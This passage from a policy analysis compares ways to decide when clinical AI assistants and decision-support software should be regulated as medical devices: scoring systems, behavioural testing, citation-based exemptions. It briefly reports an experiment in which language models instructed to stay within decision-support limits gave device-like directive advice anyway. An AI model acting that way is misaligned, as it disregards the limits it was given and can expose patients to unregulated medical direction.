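Hospitals have the strongest objection to a bright line. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that its members use algorithms to analyse large amounts of clinical data and produce recommendations for individual patients. It credits these tools with improving safety and efficiency, and has long urged the agency not to create barriers to their use. A bright line would bring simple warnings under regulation along with full treatment plans, and in Europe even simple warnings usually need outside assessment.

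A disclaimer cannot change whether a product is regulated, but careful wording might. For example, an assistant could answer a question about one woman by describing women like her. Regulators could prevent this by treating an answer as a recommendation whenever it depends on patient facts the user entered, however the software phrases it. They would then need to exempt tools that only return existing documents. Otherwise, an ordinary search engine would become a medical device whenever a doctor typed in symptoms.

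A maker can't connect an assistant to patient records by accident, so the line works well for that kind of update. It works less well for a text box, because users decide what to type and a new model may respond to the same words differently.

### A score over several features

A regulator could instead give software points for directiveness, severity, difficulty of checking and other features, and regulate any software above a certain total. The FDA's two axes and the international risk table that the European Commission wants to write into Rule 11 are simple versions of this, although both apply only to software that is already a device. The argument for a points system is that a combination of features might identify dangerous software when no single feature does.

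Choosing the weights is difficult. Suppose a regulator gave 0 to 3 points for independence and 0 to 3 for severity. Advice on an insulin dose might score 1 for independence and 3 for severity, while software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat on its own might score 3 and 1. Both total 4. If severity counts double, the insulin advice scores 7 and the antibiotic software 5. If independence counts double, the scores are reversed. With a cut-off at 6, the choice of weights would decide which product needed regulation.

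Evidence of actual harm could determine the weights, but US device law does not require makers to report harm from software that is not a device, so the regulator would know least about the products just below its cut-off. Australia's exempt category avoids part of this problem because suppliers of exempt software must report adverse events.

A score also needs a cut-off, which brings back the sharp boundary the Chamber fears. Duties could rise gradually only if even the lowest scores brought some duties. In the United States, Congress would have to agree to that, because the Cures Act excludes qualifying decision support from the definition of a device. Relabelling a tool would have limited effect as long as officials scored its output and not its label, but a maker could still lower the score by adding a weak second option to a screen that used to show one.

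### Testing what the software does

Regulators could also ignore a product's stated purpose and test how it behaves. An official or an independent laboratory would send an assistant a few hundred realistic questions and treat it as a recommender if it gave specific directions too often. The main evidence for this approach is Weissman and colleagues' experiment, in which language models told to stay within the decision-support rules gave device-like advice anyway. Researchers whose work the FDA cites consider generative AI too broad and changeable for the present device framework, according to Eglovitch, and propose examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. Their proposals are about approving such products, but the same tests could help decide which products need approval.

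A line based on test results is the hardest to evade by relabelling, since a disclaimer doesn't change a test result. It also handles updates best. The FDA is already asking how device makers should respond when a supplier changes the underlying model, and one idea is to rerun the original benchmarks and compare the results. Lenz notes that current quality rules call for new checks after a design change, but a generative product's performance may drift even when its design hasn't changed. Innolitics proposed rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes. The FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including promises to announce updates, for device makers to cite in their applications.

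The main objection is that nearly every general chatbot would fail the test, even if its maker never mentions health. Regulators could limit the test to products that companies offer for health care, but they would again have to rely on stated purpose to decide which products to test. That seems an acceptable compromise, since a company that advertises to doctors can hardly claim that its product is general-purpose.

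Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If an assistant gives no directive answer to 300 randomly chosen questions, its true rate of directive answers could still be as high as about 1%, or 1,000 a day for an assistant that answers 100,000 questions daily. Another weakness is that public test questions can end up in a model's training data. Independent bodies could keep the questions secret, but makers would then have to pay for a test before launch to find out how their product would be classified.

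A rule based on how a tool behaves would also require a change in American law, where device status depends on intended use. The FDA may look beyond the label for evidence of intent, so a company whose own tests show that its assistant often names a single drug may have created evidence against itself. The rule would need to make testing compulsory, or companies that test would be worse off than those that don't.

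### A wide exemption for cited answers to professionals

The fourth proposal would exempt software that answers health professionals' questions and cites accessible sources, even if it names a single drug or uses AI. The AHA's position lends some support to this, since it describes recommendations as one input among many and leaves the judgement to the clinician. The coalition that petitioned the FDA in 2023 also wanted unregulated software to be able to recommend a single treatment.

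Supporters can argue that doctors already rely on textbooks that no device regulator approves, and that strict rules may push doctors towards general chatbots with weaker sources. The rule is also easy to apply, because a developer can tell early on whether the product will show its sources and who will be able to log in.

Exempting tools that cite their sources assumes that a citation protects the patient, which Chanda and colleagues' study undermines. Unless regulators excluded urgent decisions, as the FDA does now, the exemption would also cover advice on a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, when the doctor has minutes to decide. It would also leave doctors with the responsibility that provider groups want developers to take.

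Makers could meet the conditions with little effort by attaching references to answers the model had already written, or by asking users to tick a box confirming that they are clinicians. Regulators could require licence checks and set a minimum share of claims that the cited sources must fully support. That minimum would be hard to meet, because the quotations in Zhang and colleagues' test often covered only part of a claim. Makers would also have to measure the share again after every model update, so the exemption would need the same repeated testing as a behavioural line.
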